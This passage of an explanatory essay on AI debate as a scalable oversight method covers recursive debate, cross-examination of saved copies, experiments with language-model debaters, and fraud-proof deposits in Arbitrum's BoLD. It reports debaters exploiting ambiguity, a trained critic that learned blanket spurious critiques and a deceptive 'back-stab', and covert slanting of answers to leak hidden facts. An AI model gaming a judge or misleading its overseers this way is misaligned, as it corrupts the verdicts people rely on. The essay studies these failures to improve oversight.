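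Random choice does not help in the halving example. Both halves have to be right, so ρ is 2 in each round, and the guaranteed chance of reaching the error after 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576. The judge could do just as well by checking one step at random. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the critic and the judge can only learn which claims are true by asking for human judgments one at a time. To do better, the critic needs some other way to know where the error is.

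### When every claim is true

So far, the false answer has always depended on a false claim. But a dishonest debater can also mislead the judge with claims that are all true, as happened in the OpenAI debates. An honest critic who has to choose one claim to dispute then has no false claim to choose.

In the primes example, suppose the dishonest debater says that there are three primes up to 5 and two from 5 to 10 inclusive, then adds them to get five primes up to 10. Both counts are correct, but the debater has counted 5 twice, and the correct total is four. An honest critic who makes the next round about either count will therefore lose.

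Barnes and Christiano deal with this by adding a question to every argument: given the answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? The honest critic can choose that question for the next round and point out the double counting. The 2019 rules already let debaters object to an argument's overall structure, and the later rules let them do so in every round.

The remedy works well when the critic can explain in a sentence what is wrong with the structure. It will probably work less well for the physics questions, where the critic has to explain why a whole approach is wrong, which is the kind of broad argument that recursion was supposed to avoid. A dishonest critic can also use the extra question, by insisting that true claims don't support a correct answer. But the critic then has to say what is missing, so the proposer at least has something definite to answer.

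Li and colleagues fix the combining rule in advance to avoid the dispute during the debate. If the rule rejects the proposer's breakdown, the proposer loses immediately. People still have to decide beforehand whether the rule is good. In the example with published papers, a majority vote would be misleading if most of the papers relied on the same faulty data.

### What the judge loses without context

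A narrow question is easier to read than a whole argument, but it may be harder to understand. For example, "There are two primes between 5 and 10" is true if 5 counts and false if it doesn't, and the judge has to look back at an earlier round to see that the proposer counted 5. Barnes and colleagues expected this kind of ambiguity whenever a debate isolates a small part of an argument. A dishonest debater can exploit it by shifting definitions between rounds.

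The judge can also miss why a step matters. In the code example, the reviewer may be right about the library version, but the function works the same way in both. A judge who sees only the last exchange might reward the reviewer for a correct but irrelevant point.

Showing the judge the earlier rounds helps, but they take time to read. Under the 2019 limits, the arguments and objections in one round can take up to 1,000 characters, or about 160 words. Twenty rounds could come to 3,200 words, more than most people can read carefully in the ten minutes the OpenAI team allowed. The halving example is still practical because each midpoint follows a fixed format and the judge can check the final step without the earlier ones.

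People can judge some steps with very little context. Ought (2020), a research organisation, wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Judging the steps of arguments one or two levels deep gave better results across a range of settings. Ought describes the analysis as exploratory, and claims about film reviews need less background than claims about floating icebergs. But the false arguments did contain some steps that looked implausible in isolation, and the honest critic in a recursive debate has to find such steps.

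### Experiments with language models

There is little evidence on how language models behave in recursive debates. Most recent experiments, including the one by Elasky and colleagues, use a simpler format in which the judge rules on the proposer's whole answer.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a cooperative method for narrowing disputes. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In each of up to five turns, both models identified the crux, meaning the premise, inference or subquestion on which their disagreement depended, and then each kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model read the exchange and gave the final answer.

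The weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which neither model could change its answer. But the two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge nearly always accepted the agreed answer. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, only 12 of 619 exchanges ended in disagreement, so the experiment provides very little evidence about whether a weak judge can decide a narrow dispute. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have scored slightly higher, at 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are trying to be right, while recursive debate has to work when one of them is trying to win with a false answer.

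*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) explores another kind of recursion, in which people or models write critiques of critiques. Each critique should be easier to judge than the one before. But the dispute doesn't have to narrow, since a critique of a critique can address the whole answer.

Guan and Hou (2026) ran the closest test in *When Debate Fails*. They had small Llama models break answers to reading questions into trees of subclaims. They describe a recursive debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack, but report results only for prover-estimator debate, where the prover picks it. Both formats need the prover to produce sensible subclaims, and these models often could not. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not represent the disputed answer, and the next had no direct connection to the first.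 Even a correct verdict on the last claim in such a chain would reveal little about the original answer. The largest model Guan and Hou trained had only 8 billion parameters, so current frontier models may well do better.

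## Cross-examination and binding answers

Recursion leaves the judge with a short claim, but that claim can be ambiguous, as the primes example showed. In the OpenAI debates, a dishonest debater could wait to see which claim the opponent attacked, then choose whichever meaning was easiest to defend.

Barnes and colleagues adopted cross-examination as the remedy, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to what was said later, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the attack.

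### How one word supports two claims

One physics debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume it takes up below the waterline) increases, so water spills over the edge.

Suppose the iceberg weighs 90 kilograms. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, so the iceberg takes up 90 litres below the waterline. At first, 70 of those litres are ice and 20 are trapped air. When the air escapes, the ice settles until 90 litres of ice are below the waterline. The displacement of the ice alone has risen from 70 litres to 90, but no water spills because the ice and air together displaced 90 litres all along.

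The dishonest debater says that "the iceberg" means only the ice when the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, but says that it means the ice and the air when the honest debater denies that water will spill.

In general, the dishonest debater tries to establish Y by arguing that X is true and that X implies Y. But X has two meanings, one that is true but does not imply Y and another that implies Y but is false. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged.

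The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge, but in the experience of Barnes and colleagues, such explanations did not work reliably. The explanation they suggest takes about 220 of the 250 available characters. The judge also cannot simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because an honest debater has to use short descriptions too.

If "the displacement due to the iceberg" had only two meanings, the honest debater could ask in the open debate which one the opponent intended. But the phrase might also refer to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, or to the air that it displaces above the waterline. If the debaters don't have room to rule out every wrong meaning, the dishonest debater will always have at least two left to choose from.

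### Questioning a saved copy

Under the 2019 rules, a debater can cross-examine instead of making an argument. The debater chooses an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it in up to 200 characters. The system makes a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing the chosen text, and the copy answers in up to 200 characters. The debater can repeat the question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

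A question takes up the judge's time only if the judge sees it. An exchange shown to the judge can be 400 characters long, which is more than the 250-character argument it replaces.

If the dishonest debater's copies consistently give one meaning, the honest debater can attack whichever part of the argument fails under that meaning. If they give different meanings, the honest debater can show the judge an answer that contradicts the dishonest debater's current position. Under the 2019 judging rules, clear evidence that a debater has been misleading should decide the debate.

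This is easy to arrange with language models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) suggests running several copies of a model, or removing the earlier messages of the debate before asking the question. In the version that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes, a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate at any point, ask whether a proposition is true or false, and bring the answer back into the main debate. Debaters can also ask such questions early to collect claims that both accept.

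*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) proposes letting debaters inspect the internal workings of the opponent's earlier copies as well as question them. A debater would then win by presenting evidence of deceptive reasoning. If the inspection tools are good enough, this would help catch a copy that answers consistently but deceptively.

### The three iceberg cases

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether the opponent's claim is about the displacement of the ice and air together or of the ice alone. Barnes and colleagues fit this question into about 130 characters and work through three possible responses.

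In the first case, the copies usually answer that they mean only the ice. The honest debater accepts that the ice's displacement increases and attacks the conclusion. Water spills only if the total displacement increases, and the ice now takes up space that the air took up before. The honest debater can make this point briefly because the judge has already seen the definition.

In the second case, the copies usually answer that they mean the ice and the air. The honest debater then attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice.

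In the third case, the copies refuse to answer or say that neither meaning is right. The honest debater rewords the question to meet any reasonable complaint and, if the copies still won't answer, shows the judge that the opponent is being evasive. Barnes and colleagues only hope this will work. They argue that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true should not be able to rely on it later, because the other debater can point to the earlier answer. A debater might still persuade the judge with answers that sound specific but are too vague to contradict.

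Cross-examination could also help with unfocused doubt, although its designers mainly meant it to address ambiguity. Suppose a critic says that a 12-step proof must be wrong somewhere, and the proposer asks ten copies of the critic which step is wrong. If they all name step 4, the proposer has a specific objection to answer. If they name six different steps, the critic is probably guessing. But an honest critic facing an obfuscated argument would have to guess too, so differing answers don't show whether the proof has an error.

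### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also lets debate decide a wider range of problems in theory. The earlier halving example worked because the memory held only 300 bits, so the judge could read each midpoint in full. If the memory holds a trillion bits, the proposer can give the judge only a short description of the midpoint, and a huge number of different states will fit that description.

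The honest critic can still manage the first round. The midpoint state that follows from the correct start differs in at least one bit from one that would lead to the false result. The critic asks the proposer for that bit and disputes whichever half the answer makes wrong. After another round or two, however, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch are vague as well. Exponentially many midpoints may fit each end, even if none fits both, so the critic can no longer find the faulty half with a practical number of questions.

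Barnes and colleagues solve this by having the critic question copies of the proposer saved at the start of the game. Each question is about a single bit, such as the 5,000th bit of memory after ten million steps. The copies may disagree, but one answer will usually be more common. Together, the more common answers describe a complete run of the program. Nobody has to write the run down, because the critic can ask about any part of it.

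The record starts correctly and ends with a false result, so it must break the program's rules at some step. The critic narrows the debate to that step by halving, as before. A single step depends on few enough bits for the judge to read. If the proposer gives the recorded values, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the proposer changes a value, the critic asks the early copies for that bit. Each copy is more likely than not to give the recorded value, so the chance that none of ten copies contradicts the proposer is less than 1 in 1,024.

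Debate with cross-examination can therefore decide problems in NEXP, while ordinary debate can decide only those in PSPACE. A problem is in NEXP if every correct "yes" has a proof that a checker can verify in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally believe it is larger. Interactive proofs have a similar gap. A checker who questions a single prover can verify only problems in PSPACE, but one who can question two provers separately can verify problems in NEXP.

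The result requires the proposer to answer questions about an exponentially long record and the critic to know what the proposer's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues justify the second requirement by making the two debaters copies of the same model, so that each knows everything the other knows. But two identical models can still learn different things during a debate if each concentrates on its own case.

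*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives a more practical result, for computations that the debaters can carry out. The proposer writes out the whole computation, the critic points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place. For the program of 1,048,576 steps in the halving example, the debate needs one accusation instead of twenty rounds. If the program takes T steps, the debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T, which is not much more than running it. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the program runs.

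*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses repeated cross-examination to prove a related result for essentially the problems that ordinary debate can decide. The number of places the judge has to check grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of checks. In both results, the judge has little to check because the critic can identify the places that need checking.

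### Substitutes for copying people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the OpenAI team looked for rules that would create the same incentives. The simpler rule is backtracking. If a debater gets a different answer than they expected, both players go back to the round the question was about, the opponent confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there. If they reach the end without backtracking, each player has correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, which is as good as if the opponent had committed to those answers at the start.

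Backtracking depends on good faith, because a player who expects to lose could keep going back and never let the debate finish. Barnes and colleagues accept this reliance on good faith with human players, since they use people only to imitate a rule meant for models.

The other substitute uses two teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate and write private notes about what they mean. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed a definition to suit his later argument, she can challenge him. Bob's partner then reads the debate and notes up to the original statement and answers the same question Bob did. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, then guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins.

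The team had not tested this version. A commenter on the writeup pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any debater with less than an even chance of winning should make a challenge, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. A dishonest debater who is about to lose could therefore raise its chance of winning to one half by guessing.

Another commenter suggested asking yes-or-no questions and making Bob's team lose outright if the two partners' answers differ. Bob and his partner could then agree to say "yes" to everything. A third proposal was to prevent this by randomly reversing the question, so that one partner might be asked whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is not a dog. This works only if the partners can't tell which version they have.

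### Obscure questions and selected answers

An honest team can also lose under the yes-or-no rule. The commenter who proposed the rule noted that the examiner could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest partners might well answer differently. In the iceberg debate, for example, the examiner could ask whether the frost on the surface is part of the iceberg. The honest argument doesn't depend on the answer, so the partners may never have agreed on one.

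The same tactic works with saved copies. If each copy is equally likely to say yes or no, ten copies will produce at least one of each answer 99.8% of the time. The original rules are safer than the yes-or-no rule because the judge can dismiss a contradiction that doesn't matter, though recognising such a contradiction is difficult in an unfamiliar subject.

Letting the examiner choose among ten answers creates a similar problem. It helps an honest examiner whose opponent usually hides the weak definition. If the opponent's copies reveal it only 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten answers reveals it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But if an honest debater's copies misstate a definition 5% of the time, the chance that a dishonest examiner gets at least one misstatement to show the judge is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

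Reporting all ten answers as a count would be a simple improvement. If nine copies answer "only the ice" and one answers "ice and air", the judge can see that the lone answer is probably a slip. The count would add only a few characters and would still expose a debater whose copies were evenly split.

Counting the attempts at each question would not stop an examiner from trying many questions in private and showing only the most damaging exchange. Asking ten copies each of twenty questions gives the examiner 200 answers to search. Even if an honest copy makes a mistake only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is about 87%. The judge sees one specific contradiction but not the many questions it took to find it. To prevent this, the rules would have to limit the number of questions as well as the number of attempts at each one.

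An honest debater may also contradict an earlier answer without making a mistake. The debater could use "displacement" for the volume of the ice in one claim and for the total volume of water pushed aside in another, and be right both times. Copies of the debater saved at those two moments would define the word differently. The judge has to read the surrounding text, which should make the change clear.

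### Delay and unstable play

Barnes and colleagues also worry that a dishonest debater could use cross-examination to delay the debate, create confusion or force a draw, most clearly by backtracking endlessly. Saved copies remove the need to replay anything, but a debater could still ask question after question about definitions that neither side disputes. Under the 2019 rules, cross-examination takes the place of an argument, so the debater at least gives up a chance to argue each time it shows the judge one of these exchanges.

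The game may also lack an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither side would gain by changing. A dishonest debater benefits if the opponent can't predict its answers, but its own copies must also agree with one another. The opponent is a copy of the same model, so it can predict anything those copies could agree on without communicating.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates can't communicate in secret, and a team loses if its members play different moves. If a team always plays rock, its opponents will play paper. If the teammates choose at random to avoid this, they match only one time in three. Whatever one team does, the other can find a better reply, so training may keep cycling through strategies without settling on one.

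An honest debater doesn't need to be unpredictable, and its copies can agree by telling the truth. So the instability might mainly affect dishonest play, which would help the honest side. Barnes and colleagues expected only that training might behave strangely, and nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

### Accurate answers with a hidden slant

A debater who answers accurately can still choose which true things to tell the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove the bridge is unsafe by selecting evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also comes to believe that maintenance was neglected, which the opponent had no reason to challenge.

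Holland and colleagues study this in a formal debate in which one debater reports the probability of each step in a computation. The cross-examiner can stop at any report it believes is wrong, and the judge then tests that report. The debater could shift every probability by a small amount, Δ, up or down depending on a hidden fact. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is less than 1/(2,400K), where K measures how sensitive the final result is to small errors, the shifts barely affect the debater's chance of winning. But over T steps, information about the hidden fact builds up in proportion to Δ²T, until the judge could work the fact out.

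For K = 1, the largest such shift is about 0.04 percentage points. Ignoring constants, Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so this method is slow. A debater should be able to convey little this way in a short debate between language models, but could presumably convey much more at once by choosing among whole arguments.

Holland and colleagues' partial remedy is to let the cross-examiner challenge the average error over several rounds. Averaging reveals a consistent slant because random errors tend to cancel out. With K = 1, a window of 256 rounds is enough to catch a shift of 1/2,400. An honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while the slanted debater wins at most 1 time in 150. The judge has to check more rounds, and the remedy works only against this kind of slant.

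### Tests with language models

The evidence for cross-examination is mostly theoretical. Barnes and colleagues thought it looked promising in several practical examples, but they did not report how often judges were right with and without it. There appears to be no published experiment in which language models debate and question saved copies of each other.

Some work uses "cross-examination" for questioning that doesn't involve a saved copy of a debater. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) includes cross-examination turns in 426 debates between models, but these are part of the ordinary exchange, and the study measures repetition rather than the judge's accuracy. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, written by a former policy debater, recommends separate phases for building a case, rebutting and cross-examining. In a human debate,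 the speaker answering questions remembers the whole debate, so the questioning lacks the main protection that a saved copy provides.

The closest test of consistency questioning took place outside debate. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a model's explanation to generate yes-or-no questions that could expose a contradiction. In one example, a guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while another hands out flyers. The model defines donating as giving items but then identifies the guest with the flyers as the one who is giving. The system generates a question about whether donating items implies giving items, and the expected answer is yes.

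Villa and colleagues tested the system on the explanations that an older model, Flan-UL2, gave for its answers to 20 questions. Human raters gave a follow-up question full marks if it could reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected answer. The best version of the system earned full marks 45% of the time and failed to produce a usable question 30% of the time. A language model working without the system's extra steps earned full marks 38.3% of the time.

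These figures measure the quality of the questions, not how many false explanations they exposed, and current models could probably write better questions. The questions tended to improve when the explanation had more sentences. A debater limited to 250 characters gives the examiner less to question, so a strict length limit could weaken cross-examination.

A simpler approach is to tell debaters to be consistent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each debater's reasoning to fit a broader position. For instance, a debater defending a false claim about American policy on supersonic aircraft also had to argue as if such aircraft had never existed. The requirement was meant to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording and drifting towards the same view. It applied in every format, so the results don't show how much it helped. An instruction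 also gives the opponent no way to prove that a debater has broken it.

### When the judge asks the questions

The judge could also ask for clarification directly, without any copies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared this with ordinary debate. Two models argued over the answer to a question about a science-fiction story that the human judge could not read. In one version the judge read a finished debate, and in the other the judge could question either debater after each round.

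Judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions should let a judge direct the debate towards whatever is still unclear. When judges went wrong, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. A judge who hasn't read the story may not know which better quotation to ask for, but the opposing debater does and can use it without waiting for a question.

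The problem is worse in consultancy, where the judge questions a single model that argues for an assigned answer. Human judges in the same study were right 78% of the time with consultancy and 88% with debate. Their most common mistake in consultancy was failing to get the important quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where people played the consultants, many of the judges' errors also happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

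More recently, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported a similar result. People's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The two groups started at different levels, so the size of the gain is harder to compare than its direction.

Questions from a judge are more useful when the judge can check the answers. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, distinguish questions that only clarify a claim from checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim. Clarifying questions can help the judge decide what to check next, but they do not count as evidence. If a conference schedule has to meet J requirements and breaks at least one, a judge who checks one requirement at random has at least a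 1/J chance of catching the problem, however persuasively the model defends the schedule.

More checks catch more false claims, but they also give the judge more chances to reject a true claim by mistake, so an honest debater can lose to a long series of fair questions. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of exposing a false claim. The judge needs 29 checks to catch it 95% of the time. If the judge also wrongly fails a true claim in 1% of checks, and a single failure means rejection, a true claim survives all 29 only about 75% of the time.

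Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult science and general-knowledge problems. For some pairs of models but not others, the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. When the answering model was told to defend a wrong answer, the questioner rejected most of its defences.

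## The last word and the price of objecting

Cross-examination can expose a spurious critique, but it doesn't remove the incentive to make one. In an experiment Wells and colleagues published in July 2026, a critic came to rely on spurious critiques.

### A critic that learned to attack everything

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, to play both proposer and critic. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, in the first set of runs and Qwen3-30B-A3B itself in the second. Training updated the debaters but not the judge.

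They tried two versions of the game. In the two-turn version, the proposer gives a solution, the critic responds and the judge decides whether the solution is valid. The four-turn version adds a reply from the proposer and then a second response from the critic. For comparison, they trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts with no critic, which they expected to do worst, and another on the answer key, which they expected to do best.

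The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both debate versions scored between the two comparison runs, as Wells and colleagues had predicted. With the stronger judge, the runs were hard to tell apart, probably because this judge could already separate right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

The verdicts got worse over the same period. In the four-turn version with the weak judge, their agreement with the answer key dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the stronger judge, but later and to a lesser extent.

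The transcripts show that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a proper proof. In the four-turn version, the critic also learned a tactic that Wells and colleagues call a back-stab, in which it first said the solution appeared correct, let the proposer reply, and then declared the solution incorrect in the final turn.

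The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain because all the published curves come from a single random seed and Wells and colleagues refined the prompts for debate more than those for the run without a critic. The evidence about the critic's behaviour is stronger, since that behaviour appeared with both judges and is visible in the transcripts.

### How accuracy can rise while verdicts get worse

Training depends on comparisons between rewards, so a proposer can keep improving even under a judge who rejects most correct solutions. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each problem and subtracted the proposer's average reward from its reward in each one. Training then made solutions that earned more than the average more likely, however low the average was.

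Suppose four of the eight solutions are right and four are wrong. Early in training, the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so the average is 60% and a right solution scores 30 points above it. Later, the critic has become so harsh that the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The average is now 12.5%, but a right solution still scores 7.5 points above it, so the proposer still gains by being right.

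The training signal does get weaker. With the later figures, the judge rejects all eight solutions about a third of the time, so the proposer learns nothing from that problem. If acceptance fell to 1% for right solutions and 0.5% for wrong ones, this would happen 94% of the time. Something similar may have happened when Kenton and colleagues removed their word limit, since the critic then won nearly every debate and accuracy fell sharply.

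A developer without an answer key would find it hard to tell whether a rejection rate is rising because the critic has become more misleading, the solutions have become worse, or the critic is catching more real errors.

### Who speaks last

Wells and colleagues trace the spurious critiques mainly to two features of the game. The critic earns reward for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong but none for being honest, and it always has the last word.

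The back-stab depends on the critic having the last word. The critic opens with a concession, so the proposer uses its only reply with no objection to answer. The critic then attacks when the proposer can no longer respond. The two extra turns were meant to let the proposer defend itself, but the exchange becomes a single unanswered attack again.

Giving the proposer the last word would prevent this, and in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues a final rebuttal helped when the judge was weak. But the proposer can also misuse the last word. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a proposer's rebuttal with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters. The rebuttal made the proposer more accurate on programming problems and on puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. On formal mathematical proofs, the proposer won more often but became less accurate, as one would expect if persuasive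 rebuttals were leading the judge to accept bad proofs.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of speaking last, because adding a rebuttal also adds a turn. A cleaner test would keep the number of turns fixed and change only their order.

### Simultaneous statements and two-sided cases

Wells and colleagues suggest that both debaters write their final statements at the same time. The critic could then no longer tailor its closing attack to the proposer's last reply. But it could still back-stab by saving its real objection for the final statement, where the proposer cannot answer it. The rules would also have to forbid new objections at that stage, and somebody would have to decide what counts as new.

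Barnes and colleagues had already adopted simultaneous moves in 2019 because they worried that moving first or last could give a debater an advantage. They used this rule in debates between people, along with the rule that both debaters build a case, but did not measure each rule's separate effect.

Simultaneous writing also leaves open which statement the judge reads last. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had the debaters write each round of rebuttals at the same time, but the judge always saw the critic's after the proposer's. A commenter on their post noted that earlier debate experiments had averaged results over both orders, which is an easy way to cancel out any effect of position.

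Two-sided cases have worked poorly with language models so far. Wells and colleagues found that two models that were free to choose their answers often gave essentially the same solution, then agreed or argued about superficial details. Elasky and colleagues tried two proposers but soon gave up, because a debater judged only on the quality of its own answer has no reason to engage with the other one. Assigning opposite answers would guarantee a disagreement but force one debater to defend a falsehood, which the original proposal was designed to avoid.

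Wells and colleagues' other remedy is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. When they published, they had tried neither this penalty nor simultaneous final statements, and they were unsure whether such fixes would together make the game robust or only lead to subtler tricks.

### Conceding or challenging an objection

The 2019 rule requires debaters to concede or challenge each objection. This lets an honest debater accept a small correction without fighting over it, and stops a dishonest debater from ignoring an awkward point.

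If the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge has to decide what the concessions mean. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted each conceded objection if the debaters had argued it out, and that no other claim had an obvious flaw, since the opponent would have pointed it out.

Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that the first of these assumptions was wrong. In their example, a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning. Any objection with a better than 10% chance of success improves that debater's position, so it is worth making even if it will probably fail. The honest debater should challenge an objection only if they are more likely to win that dispute than to win after conceding.

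Suppose the dishonest debater makes a minor objection that would succeed 15% of the time if challenged. If the honest debater would win 85% of the time by challenging it and 88% of the time by conceding it, conceding is the better choice. The judge then assumes the objection is probably valid, although the judge would have rejected it 85% of the time.

The judge can't simply correct for this by giving concessions less weight. Debaters would then be penalized less for conceding, so they would concede more often, and a dishonest proposer could admit to a serious flaw with little penalty. The right conclusion for the judge depends on how the debaters make their choices, which they base on predictions of what the judge will conclude. Barnes and colleagues left the problem open.

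### Paying to choose the next step

Barnes and Christiano introduced a direct charge the following year, to stop a dishonest debater from looping back to the same question.

At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses which part of the argument to examine next. If both will, a random draw decides which of them chooses.

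A debater should pay only if it expects the next round to improve its score by more than the price. In the earlier example of looping, the debate would take about 2.1 million rounds on average, and the dishonest debater would win about half of the draws. At a price of 1% of the value of winning, it would pay more than 10,000 times that value and still lose, so it does better by letting the debate move on.

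Delay can still help a dishonest debater if the number of rounds is limited. If each round takes 1% of the stake, a debater who needs to hold out for only five more rounds might give up 5% to avoid certain defeat. A higher rate would discourage this but would also make it harder for an honest debater to reach a distant error. Even at 1%, an honest debater loses 20% of the stake by following an argument down 20 levels, and an error 100 levels down is not worth pursuing.

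Barnes and Christiano list these payments among their solutions but report no results comparing debates with and without them. The payments also don't depend on who is right, so an honest debater pays as much for each choice as a dishonest one. Returning the money to whichever side turns out to be right would be fairer, and at least one working dispute system does this.

### Deposits in the BoLD protocol

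Arbitrum One is a network that processes transactions and reports the results to Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Ethereum does not check the results itself, but anyone can dispute a report for about seven days, after which it stands. Under BoLD, a protocol Arbitrum launched on the network in February 2025, the parties to a dispute use halving to narrow it down to a single step of computation, which Ethereum then checks. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker who got a false report accepted could steal about $10 billion.

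BoLD is vulnerable to a form of objection flooding, because an attacker can file many false reports at once and the honest side has to answer every one. BoLD therefore requires a deposit with each report. When the dispute ends, the winner gets the deposit back and the losers forfeit theirs.

*BoLD* (2024) works out how large the deposit has to be. Answering one false report takes at most k halving moves, one final proof and k + 1 updates to the clocks that time the dispute. Each of these has a fee, so the deposit S should satisfy:

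S ≥ k × (halving fee) + (proof fee) + (k + 1) × (update fee)

The forfeited deposits are then enough to repay the honest side, however many false reports the attacker files. A larger deposit makes the attacker spend more than the defender. *BoLD* defines the resource ratio as the attacker's costs divided by the defender's. In the simplest version of the protocol, the designers can make this ratio as high as they like by raising S.

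The honest side also has to put down a deposit, however, so raising S makes defence more expensive as well. Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, calculates the best compromise for this simple version. If the attacker has a budget T, the deposit is B and answering one false report costs P, then the defender needs at most:

C = (T/B) × P + B

The first term is the cost of answering all the false reports the attacker can afford, and the second is the defender's own deposit. Shoup takes T to be 3 million ether (ETH) and P to be 1.3 ETH. If the deposit is 200 ETH, the attacker can file 15,000 false reports and the defender needs 19,700 ETH. Raising the deposit to 20,000 ETH limits the attacker to 150 false reports, but the defender then needs about 20,200 ETH, nearly all of it for its own deposit. The defender's total is lowest, at about 4,000 ETH, when the deposit is √(TP), or about 2,000 ETH.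 The attacker then has to spend roughly 750 times as much as the defender.

### Whom the deposits burden

The version in use on Arbitrum One is more complicated because it narrows a dispute in several stages and requires a deposit at each. According to Arbitrum, the deposit is 3,600 ETH for a report, then 555 and 79 ETH for the two later stages. The earlier deposits are much larger because an attacker's false claim at one stage can force the defender to place a deposit at the next, where the attacker may choose not to place one. To keep the attacker paying ten times as much as the defender, each deposit would have to be about ten times the next.

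Arbitrum settled for a ratio of 6.46. A ratio of 1,000 would have required a deposit of about 1 million ETH ($2.56 billion at the price in Arbitrum's documentation) to open a challenge. A defender acting alone would need about $10.8 million at the same price to cover one deposit of each size.

An honest defender gets this money back, but has to raise it first. Deposits therefore favour rich defenders over poor ones who are equally right. Arbitrum responds that many people can pool their money in a contract that doesn't require them to trust one another, and that a single successful defence protects everyone. Defenders also share 1% of the money that attackers forfeit. Arbitrum does not give them all of it, because they might then waste effort racing to make the same moves.

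Besides repaying the defender, high deposits discourage disputes, which delay withdrawals for everyone. Arbitrum estimates that an extra week's delay on the $3.4 billion then held on the network would cost users about $3.27 million. Shoup criticises a rival protocol, Dave, for leaving users exposed to such delays. Dave requires far less money from the defender, but with its suggested deposit of 3 ETH, one false report could delay withdrawals by 1.75 days. Shoup estimates that this would cost about 200 ETH if everyone wanted to withdraw at once. After a reader asked about ordinary conditions, he lowered the figure to 1.4 ETH for average withdrawals and 24 ETH for an attack on one very large withdrawal. The right deposit therefore depends heavily on which attack the designers want to deter.

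Two other designs try to reduce the burden on honest parties. In *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), the deposits that losers forfeit in one round fund the honest side's disputes in the next, so the honest side's own deposit stays the same however many challengers there are. *BoLD* describes a deposit that rises with each competing report, from S for the first to 2S for the second, and so on. An attacker who files 100 false reports pays 5,050S in total, while an honest party who arrives last pays 101S. Honest parties never need to file more than one report, so the rising deposits fall mostly on those who file many.

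### Charging for objections in AI debate

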